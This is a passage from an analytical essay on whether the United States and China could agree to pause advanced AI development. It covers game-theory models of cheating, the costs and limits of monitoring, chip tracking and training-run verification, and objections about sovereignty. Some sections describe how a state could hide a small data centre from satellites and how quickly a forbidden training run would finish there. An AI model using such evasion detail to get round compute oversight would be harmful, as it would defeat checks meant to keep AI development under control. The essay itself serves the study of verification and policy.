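| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The leader does better by advancing in both cases, and so does the follower, so each ends up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

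If a country advancing alone is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two countries racing, the 20% becomes 40% and the same formula gives an assurance game.

| Assurance game | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| Leader advances | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader does better by pausing too once the risk of advancing alone passes 34%. A government's choice therefore depends on where it thinks the danger comes from. If it blames the haste of a race, it can expect to be careful once its rival has stopped, so cheating remains attractive. If it thinks nobody yet knows how to control such a system, it will see advancing alone as hardly safer than racing.

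The result also depends on the value of sole control. With the original risks, if it were worth less than 2 rather than 4, each government would do better to pause whatever the other did. Sheehan's doubts about a decisive advantage suggest a lower value, and Bessent's warnings of permanent subservience a much higher one. Amodei's essay contains both games. A swarm of agents that nobody controls is a danger whoever builds it, but his condition that China must not catch up fits the prisoner's dilemma.

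An assurance game can still end in a race. With the numbers in the second table, pausing is the better choice only for a government that thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too. A government that has convinced itself that its rival will never pause does better by racing, even though it would prefer that both pause. Both governments also have to see the danger. If only one does, the other is still tempted to cheat, and the first needs some protection against that.

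### Why a joint pause becomes less safe

Gan's model estimates how long monitoring could provide that protection. In it, the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap between them each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

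When the leader stops, diffusion fades, because there is less and less left to learn. The follower has to cover the last stretch mainly by its own research, and so it takes longer to catch up than the original lead suggests. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the relation would be:

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. If diffusion is four times as fast as that research, the follower takes about twice the original lead to catch up, or about 12 months for a six-month lead.

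In a joint pause, both sides stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. In the model, however, compute keeps doubling every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. The later in the pause a secret project starts, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader's time to respond therefore shrinks during the pause, even while both sides comply and the visible gap is unchanged.

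Next comes the temptation to cheat. A country that cheats unnoticed gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival resumes development and both end up with the 1.0 of a race. Keeping the agreement pays 2.5, before the cost of monitoring. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. A shorter window requires inspectors who find violations faster, and Gan measures this by the number of findings they could expect per month if a violation existed:

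least monitoring needed = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ window = 0.383 ÷ window

Finally, each country must be willing to pay for the monitoring. Mutual restraint gains each one 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 compared with racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on it. Gan sets the cost at 27 per unit of monitoring, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. The agreement therefore holds only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

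| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after monitoring costs (a race pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would be better off racing than paying for them. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheating country to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart development after an alarm, cooperation holds only until month 10.9. The same happens if, instead, compute doubles every three months rather than every six.

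Both countries could extend the limit by promising to do the same safety research and letting inspectors check it. This makes keeping the agreement less dangerous and therefore more valuable compared with cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation then holds until month 25.5.

### Equal powers have less time to react

The leader in Gan's model has time to respond mainly because the follower is weak. In the next table, the gap in ability is still six months, but the follower has more compute for its own research and depends less on diffusion. The first column gives the strength of the follower's research as the share of the leader's compute that would produce it.

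| Follower's research, as a share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never |

China has 11% to 14% of America's compute. If its developers use that compute as effectively as American developers do, China falls between the second and third rows, where cooperation lasts for months rather than a year and a half. The main example is therefore too optimistic for the current rivalry, unless monitoring is much cheaper than Gan assumes.

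A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the monitoring cost Gan usually assumes, neither side would pay for that much. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin.

This creates a conflict between making limits equal and making them safe. The weaker power will want a larger share of compute, but adding to its chips leaves the stronger power less time to respond. Cutting the stronger power's chips instead doesn't have this effect, because in the model the weaker power's catch-up time depends on its own compute, not the stronger power's. A low common ceiling is therefore safer in this respect than a high one that the weaker power can build up to, although the stronger power would have less compute to restart with after an alarm. Freezing both sides' compute would stop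 the response time from shrinking, but it would also hold the weaker power to its smaller share.

If the two countries are also equal in ability, there is no lead to erase, so a secret advance immediately puts the side that cheats ahead. The safety of restraint then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, cooperation between equals lasts 12.4 months if winning takes a 12-month lead, but can't begin if six months is enough. Equal powers therefore have a better chance of restraint if they doubt that a lead can be decisive.

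A large American advantage can also make China more likely to cheat. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get half the control if the agreement failed and they raced. If the leader expects 60% and the follower 40%, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the limit drops from 18.9 months to 2.9. For a pause to last, the follower must be far enough behind to give the leader time but still think it would do fairly well in a race. A follower in that position has good reasons to ask for better terms.

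### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and calls the calibration illustrative. The dates are useful for comparing one agreement with another, but not for predicting how long a real one would last. Several assumptions also favor the agreement. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. It also keeps the leader's own opportunity to cheat fixed at 12 months. If that opportunity shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may hold only until month 12.4.

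The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat, which works in the opposite direction. In the main example, the follower's own research is so slow that the leader, restarting on schedule, still reaches the final level of ability first, so the follower would have no reason to cheat if all that mattered was who reached that level first.

Security officials may also want a higher standard than deterrence. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the parties would pay for in Gan's example. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome under any amount of monitoring, so even if an agreement makes restraint reasonable, two governments that expect each other to race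 may still do so.

Shared fear of a race helps rivals agree on a pause, but a government that is visibly terrified of racing has no good way to deter one that isn't. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the scenario itself, where a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating. Its threat to resume development is then empty, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race safer, and cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost at once.

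### Plan A

Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. This nonprofit research group is known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

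As Gan summarises the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the purpose is to give both countries the time they need to become confident that their systems are safe, without worrying that the other is cutting corners and racing ahead.

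The plan favors a temporary pause over a permanent one for reasons that fit Gan's results. According to *Executive summary*, a blogger's account, the plan's reasoning is that a permanent pause would probably fall apart within years or decades, and that the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that someone would secretly build superintelligence.

Even so, Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, nearly twice as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example when monitoring costs half as much. It would probably last that long only if monitoring kept getting cheaper or compute stopped growing. The comparison is rough, because Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage, when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning but has not yet overtaken top scientists. Gan takes several important inputs from the AI Futures Project, including the length of the race, the 12-month catch-up time and the risk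 of catastrophe at full speed. The model therefore tests whether the plan is consistent with the project's own view of AI, and someone who rejects that view has less reason to accept the model or the plan.

Other critics doubt the politics more than the arithmetic. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would make all compute visible but not how the two governments would make decisions afterwards. That is a large gap because they are supposed to end the pause together, and one side may think its systems are safe while the other wants to wait.

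*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the plan seeks declarations and modified hardware covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, although by the project's own assessment many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. It also argues that even if engineers built them all, inspections could show each government whether the other was keeping the agreement but could not give either one a reason to stay in it once its leaders or relative power had changed.

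## What each side could check, and what checking would reveal

Gan's model includes the cost of monitoring but not what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because of what inspections reveal, rather than because they fear secret cheating, which is the usual explanation. A state that is keeping its word could prove it by allowing inspections, but it usually doesn't, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base.

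### When a deal survives

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the deal. Suppose inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching a violation. If the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a 75% chance, any level of access that gives a chance between 60% and 75% will work. If it can safely allow only enough for a 50% chance, no agreement is possible.

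The upper limit comes from a formula. A inspects B, and t is the chance that the inspections would catch a violation in a given period. The deal is safe as long as

1 + δ × W(t) + R ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

The two states divide something worth 1 in each period, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The right-hand side is therefore the value of sharing it peacefully forever. W(t) is what A could expect from a war or an arms race after inspections revealed B's weak points to it. R is what B could expect from throwing the inspectors out and arming.

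If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 10. If R is 4.1, the deal is safe as long as W is below about 5.4. Inspections that raised A's prospects in a conflict from 5 to 5.3 would be acceptable, but if they raised those prospects to 6, no division would satisfy both sides.

The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the two sides could always reach a deal, even if B could build a decisive weapon quickly. Gan finds that deals fail in such cases partly because monitoring is expensive, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat its cost as negligible.

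Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, other governments could not be sure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this problem because spies could count battleships under construction, so no country had to admit inspectors.

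### Data centres that serve civilians and armies

Satellites can count data centres too, but the work inside is harder to see. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control is difficult when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, and when it is used so widely that inspectors would learn much else about the country. Nuclear power has only the first problem. Inspectors have to look closely at a reactor to know what it is for, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI has both problems, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in what they call the "dead zone" and expect attempts to control it to fail.

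That forecast does not fully apply to a ceiling on training. The ceiling forbids any large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors only have to measure the size of a run and don't have to determine whether the model is military or civilian.

Inspections could still expose sensitive information. A single data centre might train a chatbot, rent chips to a hospital and analyse drone images for the army. To confirm that nobody is running a forbidden training job, inspectors would need to know roughly how much computing each customer uses, and a sudden rise in the army's share might reveal a coming operation. Inspectors inside the building would also see its power supply and cooling, which a saboteur would want to target. This knowledge would be especially useful if the two governments were already threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

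A government could move its military work to separate buildings and open only the civilian ones to inspectors. That would protect the army's secrets, but the closed buildings would be the obvious place to cheat.

### Four ways to check

**Counting chips.** Inspectors could record every AI chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this feasible today because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Tracking would detect chips that went missing on the way. It would reveal nothing about the models, but it would show how much compute each side had and where, which is useful to an attacker.

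Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates a chip registry and a simple location check as near-term, meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. In the location check, a server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds a cruder test, in which a buyer is asked to return a chip at short notice. A buyer who had secretly resold the chip would be unable to return it.

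Chips already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million in its records to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Each government would declare its data centres, and the other would compare the list with satellite images before sending inspectors. Inspectors can find undeclared chips and confirm that idle chips are switched off, but they also learn the building's layout, its security and some of its customers. Ansari considers inspections ready to use now.

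The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides a legal precedent, since it lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. But no member has ever used this power, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

To check a training run, inspectors need to know what the chips computed as well as how many there are. Under one proposal, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors choose a stretch at random and repeat it on a computer that both sides trust. If they get the same weights, the record for that stretch is probably accurate. Power meters can then show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes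 devices that would intercept the data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips that would log their activity.

These methods could catch a developer that lied about the size or content of a run, but they also come closest to exposing its weights, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. They are also the least ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and the chip's owner might alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, inspectors who couldn't tell what a cluster was doing might have to insist on switching it off, which would also stop its permitted work.

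**Protecting whistleblowers.** An employee may know about a secret project that no satellite or meter would detect. The American financial regulator pays people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, with asylum for informants and their families. It could start soon and would need no new technology. An informant might also reveal unrelated secrets, so Baker and colleagues recommend private channels limited to reporting violations of the agreement.

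How well this works depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. In the 1990s the outside world discovered much of what Iraq had hidden only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The scheme would probably work better in the United States than in China, where exposing a state project is more dangerous, so Beijing might learn more from it than Washington.

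### The draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses all four methods. It limits training to 10^24 operations for a new model and further training of an existing model to 10^23, so that developers can't avoid the first limit by continuing to improve an old model. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This threshold is low so that a cluster small enough to go unmonitored, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit.

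The treaty would also ban research likely to lead to superintelligence or to undermine the checks, such as methods for training one model across many small sites. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the banned research, few enough for inspectors to interview. The United States and China would lead an executive council, with a technical body beneath it. The treaty would deny AI chips to countries outside it. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a violator's project.

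Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. This would satisfy Coe and Vaynman's first requirement but make the second harder to meet. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information might leak, but they think the danger of superintelligence justifies the risk. The formula partly supports this view. If both governments believed that a race could kill everyone, each would expect to gain less by abandoning the treaty, so W and R would fall and the two sides could tolerate more openness. A government that didn't share this fear would still find the inspections unusually intrusive.

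Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more burdensome limits as political support grows. The weakness of this gradual approach is that checking may become harder in the meantime.

### Hidden sites, better methods and stolen secrets

Sceptics' most concrete worry is a hidden data centre. Satellite images can reveal large ones by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four that were smaller. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites with the time each site would need for a forbidden run if its chips worked at 40% of peak speed. It uses the draft treaty's 10^24 ceiling and the 10^27 ceiling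 in two other proposals they review.

| Size of hidden site (H100s) | What might give it away | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power and cooling needs, hard to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling plant too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Little: hospitals and hotels have similar cooling | 4 weeks | 80 years |
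| 100 | Almost nothing: it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

A ceiling of 10^27 is much easier to police than one of 10^24, but it permits far more powerful models. A violator could exceed the lower ceiling within a month at a site too small for satellites to recognise. The lower ceiling would also mean that a treaty could exempt only perhaps a few dozen chips at closed military sites, too few for any modern army.

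Koopmanschap and Barten reply that if inspectors tracked all new chips, they would only have to find those already hidden when the agreement began. Informants and sales records would help, but a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could still go undetected. That is a serious gap in a treaty with the lower ceiling, particularly since China may already have several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

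More efficient methods widen the gap every year. Barnett sorts the developments that could make a limit unworkable by how easily governments could undo them. Governments could persuade a country that refused inspections to change its mind. They would find it difficult to recover chips that had spread to many small owners, and almost impossible to erase knowledge of a better training method. Barnett gives no date after which a limit would stop being feasible, and argues that nobody could recognise that point in advance. This uncertainty is a reason to act early, but a government that doubts the danger can also use it as a reason to wait.

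Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would be widespread in five and a half to eight years. At the slowest rate of improvement Barnett mentions, threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of roughly 420 in five and a half years. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would then take about 2.4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft treaty starts monitoring. Sixteen H100s could train it in less than five days. Chip-based checks would therefore arrive too late unless governments also slowed research. At first, governments would have to rely on inspectors and informants.

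Research, however, is hard to monitor. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them using less computing power than eight H100s provide. There is no known way to find every cluster that small.

One reply is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster. The other is that most people obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Both replies weaken as AI takes over the research, because an AI system that can do it is easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists. But inspectors could monitor such systems without raising the same legal objections as surveillance of people.

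Companies as well as governments worry about losing commercial secrets. An inspector who copied a leading model's weights would steal the result of a huge investment. Baker and colleagues propose confining checks to the largest uses of compute and letting both sides vet the monitoring devices. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could read a company's code and report only whether the company had broken the rules. Each side would then have to trust that nobody had tricked or tampered with the reviewer.

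These protections look promising, but many are still only proposals. Baker and colleagues think that six largely independent kinds of check could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI, but they say countries will probably be able to evade the technical ones until research has advanced a good deal.

Identical inspection rights could also pose different risks to the two countries, and so might seem unequal to both. American developers who keep their weights private have more to lose from a leak than Chinese developers who publish theirs. But the Chinese state is more secretive in general, and Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find any foreign inspector more threatening.

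### A rule that leaves no trace

The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement would be far harder to check than a limit on training. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity, whereas a single software setting may determine whether a drone waits for a person's approval.

Suppose Chinese officers showed American inspectors a drone that would not fire until an operator pressed a button. The demonstration would show only how that drone worked that day. A software update the next morning could remove the requirement from the whole fleet, and satellites could not detect the change. To verify compliance, the inspectors would need repeated access to the software of every armed system and a way to confirm that the weapons actually used the software they had read. They would also learn how the drones find targets and how to confuse them,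 so proving compliance would require nearly the same access as defeating the weapons.

Monitoring large data centres wouldn't solve this, because the software for a narrow military task can be small. Records of human approval wouldn't solve it either, because an army could fake them.

Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered weapons that each side could count without the other's help, such as missiles in silos. By contrast, the United States and China have so far agreed most readily on human control of AI, which neither can observe in the other. They have not agreed to limit training or data centres, although they can see some data centres from space.

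Governments are probably more willing to promise human involvement in weapons decisions than to accept a ceiling on AI training because the promise doesn't take away any of their chips, and they can change the software if they change their minds in a war. A ceiling on training would be easier to check because it restricts something large and expensive, but governments would find it harder to accept for the same reason. The promise about nuclear weapons may hold without checks, since each side had its own reasons for making it. A similar promise about drones may not, because waiting for a human could lose a battle.

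Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies like AI, governments should try to regulate behaviour rather than capabilities. For instance, they could forbid AI systems to attack nuclear command networks and respond if one did. Investigators could look for evidence of an attack without having read the attacker's code beforehand. But as Vaynman and Volpe admit, the response comes only after the damage.

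### Steps that need little checking

A notice that an AI system has malfunctioned needs much less proof than a promise not to build one. The sender chooses what to disclose, and the receiver can compare the message with its own observations. If one side stays silent, the other is no worse off than before the agreement. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September works this way.

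A notice can mislead, though, if a government describes a deliberate attack as an accident. Officials could better judge such a claim if they had discussed in advance what an accident looks like. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with two examples: an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, and a collision between two countries' drone ships. It also recommends that experts work out what the nuclear understanding means in practice. Sceptics reply that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, including one on cybersecurity in 2015. That is a good reason not to rely on its promises, but a weaker objection to a crisis line, which doesn't require either side to disarm.

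Sun would leave sensitive questions, such as which other weapons the principle of human control should cover, to unofficial talks among scholars and retired officers. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want more scientists in such talks, including some from the American national laboratories. Scientists would especially help with verification, because diplomats can't tell on their own whether a monitoring device would leak secrets.

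Other steps would prepare for real limits. Barnett proposes that the two governments tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Sharing the locations would reveal little, since satellites can already find the biggest sites, but the reports on models would be harder to confirm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents checks on exported chips as practice for wider agreements. These checks would be one-sided, because the United States would check on its customers without being checked itself.

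A fairer trial would use one civilian data centre in each country, with no military customers and no valuable models. Each side could install monitoring devices in the other's data centre and try to cheat the devices installed in its own. Both could record anything the devices revealed beyond the agreed facts. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment, but not this specific arrangement. If the devices leaked too much even in these data centres, neither government would allow them near a military site.

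## Strategic autonomy as the United States and China invoke it

A government could refuse a limit on AI even if monitoring devices worked perfectly and leaked nothing, because it wanted to keep the decision to itself. It would be protecting its strategic autonomy, its ability to decide and act on its vital interests without depending on another state's consent or supplies.

### What the term covers

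Politicians often say autonomy when they mean legal sovereignty, self-sufficiency or dominance. Finke quotes a definition of legal sovereignty as a state's "complete autonomy and self-determination" in its affairs at home and abroad. This sovereignty is a right, and a state can have it without strategic autonomy, which is an ability. A country whose army buys all its AI chips from one foreign supplier is fully sovereign in law, but the supplier's government can stop the country's plans by withholding the chips. A state also exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, though it may end up with less autonomy.

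Strategic autonomy is the ability to decide freely, while self-sufficiency means making everything at home. A country that makes no chips can still decide freely if it has two competing suppliers and a large stock of spare chips. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, drew this distinction in New Delhi, calling complete technological self-containment "unrealistic for any country" but strategic autonomy "a necessity for independent nations" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

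Dominance, unlike autonomy, is the ability to decide for others. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an American executive order on AI exports was meant to secure continued technological dominance by spreading American technology, standards and governance models around the world. The distinction matters for equivalent limits because two rivals can't both be dominant, though both can be autonomous.

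American officials seldom use "strategic autonomy" about their own country. In New Delhi, Kratsios was recommending it to governments he hoped would buy American AI. For the United States, American officials prefer "national sovereignty" or "self-determination", but they make the same claim, that nobody else should have a say in what the country builds.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the objection to binding limits runs as follows:

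1. A state must be able to decide for itself how to stay secure.
2. Advanced AI will determine whether it can.
3. A binding limit on AI hands part of that decision to others.
4. Therefore a state must refuse binding limits on AI.

States do not follow the first premise as stated. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the right to defend its whole country against nuclear missiles, and they mostly kept that promise for 30 years. But no major power has given up the final decision on a matter that could destroy it. The premise is sound if it covers only such matters.

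The second premise is a forecast. If AI turns out to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", as Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, a state without its own advanced systems would depend heavily on states that had them. But the forecast justifies keeping only AI that affects the balance of power. It is no reason to refuse Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons, since the United States and China have already renounced such weapons by treaty. The premise also depends on a state controlling the AI it builds, because a system that ignores its owner's instructions adds nothing to the owner's ability to decide.

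Whether the third premise holds depends on who can change the rule later. Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling on training runs and requires both governments' signatures to alter it. Each government knows exactly what it has given up when it signs, and can't be made to give up more without its consent. If a council can lower the ceiling by majority vote, each government has also handed over decisions that it can't foresee. Finke finds a similar problem in letting a council of experts decide when to raise the ceiling. A government that fears AI more or less than the experts do would see their ruling as a limit on its sovereignty. Even the first kind of treaty takes something away from each government, but it also gives each a say over its rival's programme that it would not otherwise have.

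The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, even if they are all true. They compare a state under a limit with a state that decides everything alone, but no state decides everything alone while its rivals are also building AI. The argument also needs the premise that refusing the limit leaves a state with more control over its own security than accepting it would. Neither government has made much effort to show this.

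### The American objection

In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that, in the same speech, the United States instead wanted countries to keep control of their own AI policies.

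The United States repeated the point a month later in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). It called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. It also called compliance with existing arms control agreements essential and predicted that AI would increase confidence in them. So Washington does not object to binding limits on dangerous technology as such.

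Kratsios put the objection most broadly in New Delhi, where he warned countries against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Almost any agreement could be rejected on these grounds, as symbolic if nobody can enforce it or as a sacrifice if somebody can. The same objection would rule out the nuclear agreements that American diplomats want other countries to obey. Kratsios also argued that international management of AI in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely because it concentrates control of the technology. That is a serious worry about a world AI agency, but it applies much less to two governments that each observe a limit and monitor the other.

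Trump's version of the argument is about China as much as the UN. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported on 13 September that he accepted some regulation, without saying what kind, and blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026) reported that he then wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown.

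At the General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared people who fear AI with those who had warned about global warming. He also said that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported. On 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) pointed out that this contrasted even with Xi's position.

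These statements mix several objections. Only the objection to an international agency telling a government what to build is about autonomy, and a government that holds it could still sign a treaty that the two parties enforced themselves. The fear that China would gain most is about relative gains, and a limit that bound China to the same degree would partly address it. The confidence in a strong president and the Justice Department implies that national law is enough, but American prosecutors have no power over a laboratory in Hangzhou.

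The usual answer to that last difficulty, which Bessent gave after the Shenzhen summit, is that the American lead protects the United States. A lead may help against hostile Chinese systems, but not against accidents. Relying on a lead also turns a claim to autonomy into a claim to dominance, because only one country can be ahead and China could not have the same protection at the same time.

A single government also cannot keep AI as it is. If Washington adds no rules, American and Chinese companies will keep improving their models, and the AI that Trump wanted to leave alone will be different within a year.

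### The Chinese objection

Beijing says it wants the UN to write international rules on AI. At the September meeting of the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, Xinhua reported. Zhang (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that inviting the two companies highlighted China's commitment to global AI governance. Xinhua's report named four invited speakers, none from a Chinese company.

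China objects to limits that the United States designs. The foreign ministry, in its charge of fearmongering, and the Global Times, in its attack on Amodei's "Cold War playbook", both treat talk of safety as a new form of containment. American export controls on chips make that suspicion plausible. It may still be wrong about a particular proposal, since a limit that a rival suggests for selfish reasons can also make China safer.

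The fullest statement of the autonomy argument comes from the Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, in the article Geopolitechs relayed on the A Coruña declaration. Jin wrote that the current framework could entrench Western technological hegemony and restrict developing countries' technological autonomy. Jin also argued that China, as it catches up in military AI, needs strategic space to develop and deploy its own systems without outside interference.

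Jin also thinks that principles such as "responsible use" favour countries that started early. Suppose armies may field autonomous drones only after "appropriate testing". A country that has tested drones for ten years already has the ranges, data and trained staff, and its practices are likely to become the standard for what is appropriate. A newcomer has to build all this before it fields anything. Negotiators could reduce this disadvantage by writing down which tests count or by sharing test facilities. A vague rule can also help the newcomer, which can declare its own testing appropriate.

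Jin thinks Washington refused to sign for much the same reason, to protect its freedom to develop military AI. If so, both countries rejected the same text to keep their freedom, the United States so it can stay ahead and China so it can catch up. A common ceiling on training could meet China's demand for equal technological freedom, because it would let China match the largest permitted run, but no equivalent limit could guarantee that the United States stays ahead.

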